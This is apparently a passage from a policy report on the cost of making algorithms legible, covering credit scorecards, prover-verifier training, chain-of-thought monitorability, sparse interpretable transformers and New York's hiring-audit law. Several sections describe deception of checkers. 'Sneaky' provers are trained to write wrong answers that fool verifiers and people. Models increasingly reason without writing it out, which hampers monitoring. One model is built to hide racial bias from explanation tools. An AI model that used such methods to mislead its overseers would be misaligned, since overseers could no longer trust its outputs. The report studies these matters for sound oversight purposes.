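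A targeted explanation also requires the regulator to know what it is looking for, and policy on that can change. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US regulators could once challenge a credit rule for disparate impact, meaning that it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB abolished this ground from 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that it survives in many state laws and in the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not credit cards. A state is now more likely than the federal government to pursue the aim that Blattner and colleagues gave their regulator.

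### A coupon policy in one sentence

Zhang sets a stricter standard than the courts have. The explanation must be the entire rule and fit into a sentence that a sales assistant could say to a customer. Zhang tested this standard on a trial in which an electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a randomly chosen half of 176,961 households before December 2003. The random assignment allowed Zhang to estimate what the retailer would have earned under mailing policies it never used.

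The best three-clause rule selects customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the previous two years but did not spend a lot in spring, as well as customers who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earned $2.80 per customer, compared with $3.03 for the best black box, a neural network, and $2.42 for mailing the coupon to everyone. The short rule cost the shop 23 cents per customer, or 7.5 percent of profit, but earned 16 percent more than mailing everyone.

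The real cost may be smaller. Zhang could not statistically distinguish the profits of rules with more than three clauses from the network's. The three-clause rule also did about as well as another well-regarded black-box method, which earned $2.78. Zhang thinks this is because customers in this trial didn't vary much in how they responded to the coupon, and expects black boxes to do better with more varied customers or more data.

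The two policies earned similar profits from rather different people. Each selected about 18 percent of customers, but only 6.3 percent of all customers were on both lists, so the short rule would give no coupon to roughly two-thirds of the customers the network chose.

Zhang also built the network first and then looked for the three-clause rule that best imitated it. This rule earned only $2.59 per customer, because a rule that imitates a black box also copies its mistakes. A firm that has to use a short rule should therefore learn it directly from the data, as Rudin also recommends.

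Zhang imagines a firm with 10 million customers that faces a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine for not explaining its decisions. The expected fine is $2 million, less than the $2.3 million that the short rule would cost in one month, so the firm might prefer to break the law. This comparison probably exaggerates the burden. The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions cover decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a $10 coupon hardly has such an effect. A company may also be able to comply without reducing its whole rule to a sentence.

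A firm can also lose profit without an equal loss in total welfare. If the shop sends a coupon to someone who would have bought a coffee maker anyway, it loses $10 and the customer gains $10. The only net loss is the postage. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that black-box targeting can help consumers when firms compete for them, because accurate models help firms make better offers. A monopolist could use the same model to charge each customer as much as possible, in which case a simpler rule would protect customers. In lending, both sides lose when a cruder model refuses someone who would have repaid, because the bank misses out on the interest and the applicant doesn't get the loan.

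### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that any simple rule, as they define it, has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group. This challenges the common assumption that a simple rule is fairer because everyone can check it. Their definition covers rules that sort applicants by a few characteristics and give everyone with the same characteristics the same average score. Short decision trees and lists of rules work this way, but other kinds of readable model may not.

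They give the example of a college that stops reading admission essays. To add some numbers, suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, and half of them come from a disadvantaged group with worse schools. Sixty of the 100 advantaged applicants wrote a strong essay, but only 30 of the 100 disadvantaged ones did. A strong essay predicts success equally well in both groups. Without the essays the college can't tell the applicants apart, so it fills 30 places by lottery. On average it admits 15 disadvantaged applicants and 13 or 14 strong writers. If it instead reads the essays and admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, both numbers rise to 30.

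Their second result is that simplifying a rule can create a reason to discriminate. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more about an applicant's ability from their background. If it ignores the essays, background helps predict ability, because 60 percent of advantaged applicants are strong writers and only 30 percent of disadvantaged ones are. A college that wants strong writers then has a reason to favor advantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on rules that forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the rules took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess at the missing information.

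The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but a firm might not choose it. If the college in the example preferred strong essays, it would fill its 30 places from 90 strong writers, and on average only 10 of those admitted would be disadvantaged, compared with 15 under the lottery. To improve on the lottery in both essay quality and the number of disadvantaged students admitted, the college has to prefer a disadvantaged applicant over an advantaged one with an equally good essay. US law generally bars lenders from giving a similar preference based on race or sex.

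The credit-card test fits this reading. Left alone, the lender chose a black-box model with a larger approval gap than the five-variable models had. Another complex model improved on the simple ones in both accuracy and equality, but the lender had no reason to use it until a regulator intervened.

### Explanation and competition

Mohammadi and colleagues describe a harm that could occur even if Rudin is entirely right. In their model, explaining a decision is free and doesn't reduce accuracy. Two firms, such as lenders, compete for customers, and a customer's benefit from choosing a firm is

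θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d,

plus a constant. Here q is the quality of the product, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's dissatisfaction with the explanation. It depends on the distance d between the explanation the customer would like and the one the firm gives, and on t, which measures how much customers mind a poor fit. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full one.

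Suppose one lender's explanations suit people with a salary and the other's suit the self-employed. Each lender can then charge its own kind of customer a little more, because switching would mean a less helpful explanation. As ξ rises, this difference shrinks. At ξ = 1 every customer finds both explanations perfect, and the lenders can compete only on quality and price. Under some conditions they end up with the same quality and the price falls below the cost of providing it, so both leave the market and their customers lose the product.

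The harm in the model therefore comes from requiring full explanations. More explanation makes society better off up to the point where firms leave. If the regulator chooses the required level well, a mandate generally does at least as well as letting firms decide whether to explain. The mandate adds nothing when customers care little about explanations, since both firms then offer them voluntarily.

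This result does not justify predicting that banks will close if they have to explain their decisions fully, because real lenders also differ in their branches, brands and other products, which would soften price competition. In the model, customers value an explanation as a product feature and each buys from one of the two firms, so the model leaves out applicants who need an explanation because both lenders have refused them.

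## What does it cost to make a large language model readable?

A bank can replace its credit model with a scorecard because a credit model only has to turn a table of facts into one number. Nobody knows how to write a scorecard that summarises a contract or finds the error in a program. Large language models do this work by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then adds one. Each step can involve billions of parameters, so language models have no equivalent of the short rules that lenders can use with little loss of accuracy.

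Suppose a bank asks a language model how much a loan applicant can afford to repay each month. An overseer could read three things. The first is the answer, which might be €310 with a few lines of supporting arithmetic. The second is the chain of thought, a longer draft that many recent models write before answering, in which they try approaches and correct mistakes. The third is the internal computation, meaning the multiplications that produced each token. Each needs its own method to make it readable, and the extra computing required ranges from almost none to a thousandfold increase.

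### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked whether a capable model can write answers that a less capable reader can check. They used grade-school maths problems. A model rewarded only for correct final answers became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. The training did not reward the model for making the steps before the answer readable.

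Their remedy is a game between two language models. A small verifier reads a solution and estimates how likely it is to be correct. A larger prover writes the solutions and plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. In each round, the researchers train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using problems whose answers they know, and then train the prover against the new verifier. The sneaky solutions expose errors that the verifier misses, so the next verifier can learn to catch them.

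The game aims at two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game leads to both. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the researchers looked for a high rate of acceptance and a low rate of deception.

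The researchers hoped that solutions written for a small model would also be easier for people to check. As training went on, people did judge the helpful solutions more accurately, but they got worse at judging the sneaky ones. A developer who uses this method therefore ends up with a model that is good at fooling people as well as one that is easy to check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax. Some of it may be due to unfinished training, because the helpful prover was still improving in the later rounds.

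A 20-point loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if it makes errors easier to catch. Suppose a firm gives each model 1,000 problems. The more accurate model gets 200 wrong, and if nobody can tell which, all 200 go through. The checkable model gets 400 wrong, but if a checker catches three-quarters of them, only 100 go through and the firm has to redo 300. Where undetected errors are expensive and redoing the work is cheap, the less accurate model is the better choice. These catch rates are invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

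### Splitting the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee thought it better to separate two demands that Kirchner and colleagues had combined, accuracy and checkability. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, froze it, and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer. As before, a sneaky model is used to test the verifier, in this case a sneaky translator that is given the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

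They compared the models on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3 |

The last row is Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier method. Compared with that version, splitting the work recovers 34.6 of the 34.7 points lost, and the remaining 0.1 is about one problem in the whole test.

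This evidence is too limited to show that the tax has disappeared. Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the translated solutions, and they report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured. Their solver was a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and leading models can now solve problems far harder than grade-school ones. The earlier method also lost 35 points in their tests, compared with 20 in the original study by Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the tax may have arisen because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. If so, a simpler fix, such as giving it that room, might have recovered some of the same accuracy.

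The translator leaves the solver unchanged, much as a post-hoc explanation leaves a bank's model unchanged. A reader can check a mathematical solution line by line, and it doesn't matter whether the solver reached the answer that way. But a loan applicant who reads "debts too high" can't verify from those words that the debts caused the refusal, or that the loan would have gone unpaid. Adding a translator, the least demanding way to make a language model's output legible, therefore suits tasks where a correct argument is enough, such as mathematics and some programming, better than decisions about people.

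When the solver is wrong, the translator in the idealised game would try to make the wrong answer convincing, because its task is to defend whatever the solver concluded. In practice, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that a highly persuasive translation of a wrong answer earns less than a mildly persuasive one. This correction requires knowing the right answers during training, but developers often don't know them for the questions where they most want help.

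### Reasoning in a single language

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of how the draft is written. As a result, an early version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote drafts that were hard to read and mixed languages. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the draft that were in the intended language. If that language was English, a 1,000-word draft with 900 English words would score 0.9, and DeepSeek added this score to the reward for accuracy. Performance fell slightly, but the company accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable drafts.

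The requirement did little harm because it was modest. English words can be counted without understanding the argument, and a draft entirely in English can still skip the step that mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this partly to better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Training a model directly on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative, which is a good reason for developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

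### Setting most of the weights to zero

Reading the internal computation is much harder. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many.

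In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that would not spread each concept over many units. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and its weights are the parameters that connect one unit to another. The researchers started with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of it to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

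They trained the models on Python code and then gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of units, that could do the task by itself. They froze every other unit at its average value, which removed the information it carried. The circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

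One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections and follows much the same procedure a programmer might have written. Early in the network, one unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

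Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets in a very long nested list. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The prediction tested their understanding of the circuit better than a plausible explanation would, because it could have failed. The shared mistake also suggests that a small readable model can reveal faults in unreadable ones.

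### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of parameters fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became simpler and the model became worse at predicting code. They show the loss of capability as a curve, so there is no single figure for it at a given size. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, so a developer can recover some of the lost capability by making the network larger.

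Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. A training run that costs €1 million for a dense model would cost €100 million to €1 billion for a sparse one, and a one-cent reply would cost €1 to €10.

The chips that run AI models get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H100, a common chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so the chip must either multiply the zeros too or skip them and work at the slower rate. Training takes extra work because the program also has to evaluate changes to the zero weights to determine which should become nonzero again.

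Gao and colleagues list several software improvements that would reduce the penalty. They expect some of it to remain even with chips designed for the purpose, because a chip that sends every weight to its own destination needs extra space for wiring. They conclude that models of this kind are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". So far they have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

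Making a model readable also takes human effort. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then spent about a working day studying each one by hand. Closing a quotation is one of an enormous number of things that even a small coding model can do.

### How much of a sparse model can anyone explain?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the work and dropped the list of tasks. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. Another language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers tested the rule on text that had not been used to write it.

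Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 10 units. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the error down by 8, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule does *not* apply brings the error down by 1, a recovery of 0.1. The score is

score = min(recovery where the rule applies, 1 − recovery elsewhere) = min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8,

and a weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since "everywhere" would otherwise be a perfect description of any weight.

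In the strictest version of the test, which used ten separate pieces of new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed. The figure was 9.6 percent in a sparse model that Drori trained on children's stories, 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4 percent in a small dense model trained on general text.

Sparsity clearly helps, but about 85 percent of the weights that have any effect in the best model still lack a reliable one-line description. Some may need a longer description or make sense only in combination with other weights. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

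### Building with readable parts

Sparsity is one of several ways to design a language model for readers. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, changed the units themselves. Oskin's units combine two signals, A and B, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (present):

A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 − B)

If A detects a comparative adjective and B detects a question, the second unit responds to comparatives outside questions. The formula is easy to read as long as the signals stay close to 0 or 1, since a value of 0.5 is ambiguous. Oskin therefore added a penalty for intermediate values, the average of v × (1 − v) over all of a signal's values v. The penalty is greatest at 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1.

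The penalty ruined the model when it was set too high. A signal that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest has a penalty of zero, but so does a signal that is always 1. Training reaches the constant signal more easily, so many units got stuck at one value, which made them perfectly decisive but uninformative. Oskin fixed this by also requiring each signal to vary across inputs. In the final model, 78 percent of the signals in one main type of layer and 50 percent in the other were both decisive and responsive to context. The model performed as well as a conventional baseline.

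If that result holds for larger models, it weakens the case that readable internals must come with large drawbacks. However, Oskin's percentages measure how the signals behave, not whether a person understands them. Most signals in the first type of layer were selective, but only about half had an output that matched a recognisable category of words. Abstract concepts were spread over many units, as in ordinary models. In one variant, Oskin forced the units to be more independent. This made single concepts easier to edit, but Oskin left open whether it also made the model worse at combining ideas in unfamiliar ways.

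*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers several other designs. In one, researchers trained an existing language model further so that each attention head attends to only a few earlier tokens. This keeps performance close to the original and avoids training a new model from scratch, but it makes only the attention patterns easier to read. An older design made units compete so that more of them specialised in one concept. The weaker signals still carried mixtures of concepts, and a later step in the network amplified them again, so making one part of a model readable can just shift the mixing to another part.

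### Where interpretability research stands

Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability study finished dense models without changing their design. Barez and colleagues describe real progress in this work. Researchers can extract thousands of recognisable concepts from large models, trace some of the steps behind a particular reply, and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a concept. The circuits they find typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour under study.

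One of the more detailed techniques is to train a readable substitute for part of the network. For a model with nine billion parameters, this can already take thousands of hours of chip time, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for the largest models. Other methods need less computing, such as training a simple classifier to detect one chosen concept in the model's internal activity, but they give a coarser picture and find only what someone thought to look for.

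Researchers with complete access to a tiny network can still disagree about what it is doing. In 2023 one team published an account of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. Another team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation. Each team could see every parameter. Science normally proceeds in roughly this way, but such revisions would be a problem for a regulator who had certified the first explanation.

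Barez and colleagues also note that the field has largely assumed, without testing, that understanding a model makes it safer. They think interpretability is worth pursuing alongside behavioural tests, but they don't regard it as a guarantee of safety.

### Do the costs shrink?

Some of these costs have already fallen. Kim and Lee's experiment suggests that much of the legibility tax on answers came from asking one model to do two jobs. Drori's design, which puts a sparse core under a dense output stage, loses less capability than a fully sparse model, according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. Automated descriptions save researchers some time. The hundredfold penalty for scattered weights seems likely to last longer because it comes from how chips move numbers, but it applies to only one method, and Oskin's units avoid it.

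Readable models can fall further behind dense models even as the compute needed to train them falls, because dense models keep improving too. Developers care about this gap. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a firm restricted to a method that needs 100 times more compute would be a little over three years behind its competitors. At 1,000 times, it would be about five years behind. Both figures assume that the multiple stays the same as models grow, which nobody has shown for sparse models anywhere near the frontier.

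### What would a mandate do to a method that works only at small scale?

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, Christoph Winter argues that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability. Barez and colleagues disagree, at least about readable internals. They argue that full transparency before release may be unachievable, and that waiting for it would delay useful products and the experience gained from using them. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes uses. Those exceptions could be broad, since the EU already lists lending as a high-risk use.

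Suppose a law required readable internal computation in every model above a certain size. A size threshold appeals to legislators because the largest models probably pose the largest risks, but the rule would apply at the sizes where weight-sparse training stops working. Developers could then withdraw their large models, fall years behind competitors abroad, or persuade the regulator to accept a weaker meaning of "readable". The last seems most likely. The regulator would need a number to enforce, and Oskin's stuck units show how a model can score better on a reasonable-looking measure while becoming more decisive and less informative.

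A legibility requirement would be easier to meet for small models. A company that wants a model only to extract figures from payslips might be able to afford a sparse one even at a hundred times the cost, because an ordinary small model costs little. The public would gain less, since such a model has few ways to cause harm and anyone can test it on payslips.

A regulator could also ask developers to make only part of a model's computation readable. Gao and colleagues have experimented with training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connecting layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, the dense model changed its choice of closing mark. They suggest using this method for a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests. This would describe part of the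 dense model for a fraction of the cost of rebuilding it. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model may not work in quite the same way as the dense one.

A better argument for a mandate is that it could spur research. A company gains little commercially from a model that costs 100 times more to run, so it has little reason to improve the method unless someone requires or pays for the result. For this purpose, the rule should state what a reader must be able to do, such as predict a failure, and leave the method open. Gao and colleagues published their sparse models in November 2025. If a law had prescribed weight sparsity the following spring, it would have committed developers to the hundredfold increase in running costs a few months before Oskin reported readable units with no measured loss in quality.

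## Do explanations and audits show overseers what they need to know?

A company can satisfy a legibility mandate without anyone learning much. A bank can send a refused applicant an accurate explanation that she misreads, or commission an audit report that its examiner never opens. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test whether people make better decisions with them.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

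Supporters of interpretable models usually assume that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four online experiments involving 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that added up either two or eight weighted facts about each apartment. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

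For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were odd: one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it gave bathrooms a large weight and did not account for the mismatch.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense it was easier to understand. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better to accept the model's price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's error less than people who couldn't.

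A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In the third, seeing the weights made no difference to how well people corrected the error. Those participants had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, which may have made them notice the strange layout. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't been warned, but made essentially no difference if they had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

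If the same is true of lending, a bank might catch more errors by flagging unusual applications, or asking loan officers for their own view first, than by showing them the formula. But the participants were laypeople who earned at most $2.50 and worked with one simple model of one housing market.

As in the pneumonia study, a readable model made a flaw easier to find. The researchers could see that the model overvalued bathrooms, which allowed them to design the apartment with three bathrooms. An examiner looking for a model's flaws may therefore get more from a readable rule than a loan officer who uses it fifty times a day.

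### Do professionals do better?

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose patients with breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, and biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, which could have alerted them to the problem. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

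A study of skin cancer was more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Melanoma Diagnosis Accuracy* (Chanda et al., 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with an ordinary AI system and with one that explained its diagnoses. The explanations, which named features that dermatologists already look for in a mole, raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Clinicians given the marked X-rays had to work out why an area mattered. This may explain the different results, though the studies differ in many other ways.

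Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI and found that, on average, adding explanations made no significant difference to how well the two performed together. Some explanations may still work, since the average covers both good and bad ones, but the result suggests that a regulator should ask for evidence from users before accepting an explanation.

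### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Post-hoc explanations can also be wrong about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe one common kind as a simple approximation of the model's behavior near a particular case. That approximation may not hold for an applicant with different finances.

Another common kind of explanation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the payoff is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score, and the players are the facts in the application. The software adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score. But it has to fill in the facts it hasn't added yet, and how it does this can change the explanation.

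Suppose a bank's model gives 80 points to applicants with a high income and 40 to those with a low income, and ignores savings. Half the applicants have high income and high savings, and the other half have little of either. The average score is 60, so an applicant with a low income is 20 points below it. One version of the method fills in a missing income at random from all applicants, and it attributes all 20 points to income. Another fills it in from applicants with similar savings. Low savings always go with low income here, so once the software knows the savings it already expects a score of 40. The share it attributes to savings is

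½ × (60 − 40) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 10,

where the first term covers the order in which savings come first and the second the order in which they come last. The bank would tell the applicant that low savings cost her 10 points, although the model never looks at savings. She could save for a year and get exactly the same score.

Both versions are in use, and researchers are still working out how to judge them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) is a human-centred audit of the benchmarks for Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings.

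A firm can design a model so that its explanations mislead. Popular explanation tools feed a model altered applications, some of which look unlike any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial one. The explanations largely hid the role of race. An explanation can fail in this way even when it is aimed at the exact point of conflict between regulator and firm, if the firm knows which tool will produce it.

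### New York's audits of hiring software

An auditor can get around this problem by counting the software's results for real applicants. New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that score or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates who live in the city before using the tool on them.

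For each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group).

If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the pass rates are 20 and 15 percent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional sign that a hiring practice needs a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. According to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

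The law doesn't require auditors to check anything beyond these calculations, such as whether the tool picks good workers or how it treats older or disabled applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They aren't allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, so people who don't state theirs are only counted in an "unknown" category.

Employers that use the same hiring tool may share one audit of it, as long as each contributes its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.6. At the other companies it passes 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50 percent for men and 48 percent for women, so the first company can post a ratio of 0.96. Although that figure is correct, an applicant to the first company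 can learn almost nothing from it about her chances there.

### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each search. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

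The count can't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same software to choose candidates, and one gives its score 50 percent of the weight while the other gives it 30 percent and the CV 40 percent. Only the first needs an audit, and each company decides for itself whether it needs one.

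An employer without a visible audit may therefore use no such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have received bad results and kept them private. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 posted audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6 percent if 300 did.

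The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. The law therefore changed at least one company's behaviour, though not necessarily for the better, since nobody has to audit the human recruiters who take over.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers could also have withheld unfavourable audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that failing to comply could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a bad audit might reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

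The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. But the study's main lesson, that the city can't measure compliance without knowing who uses the tools, doesn't depend on the sample. The city could learn this from a register in which employers declare the tools, for instance. At present it doesn't even collect the audits in one place.

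### What the city missed in the audits it had

The city relied on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, along with any notice they received. Applicants who weren't told about a tool are unlikely to know its name, so the system is least effective at catching employers that disclose little.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper summarises it in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff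 found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences of opinion. The overseer had the documents but lacked the ability or the time to read them properly. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help, but according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, it didn't do so consistently.

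The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement in several areas, including automated decisions, though law firms have some interest in predicting this because they sell compliance advice. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which starts in October 2027, will require employers to notify candidates but won't require an audit. If someone sues for discrimination, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test, and it leaves the evidence to a court that can hear both sides.

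### Do audits drift toward paperwork?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power gave a more general reason for doubting audits. In Britain, audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't repeat a year of teaching to see whether it was any good, but can much more easily check that the school has a procedure for reviewing its teaching and records showing that staff follow it. Power argued that audits therefore tend to examine an organization's systems of control instead of its work, and that organizations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. The multitask model predicts something similar, since procedures are easier to score than quality.

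Local Law 144 fits this argument only partly, because an impact ratio measures what happened to applicants, not whether the employer followed a procedure. But the law requires an employer to have an audit done and post it, whatever the result, so an employer can comply while using a tool that rejects most women.

Power describes a tendency, and experiments show that audits can avoid it. In 2007 the economist Benjamin Olken reported on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for some villages to be told in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

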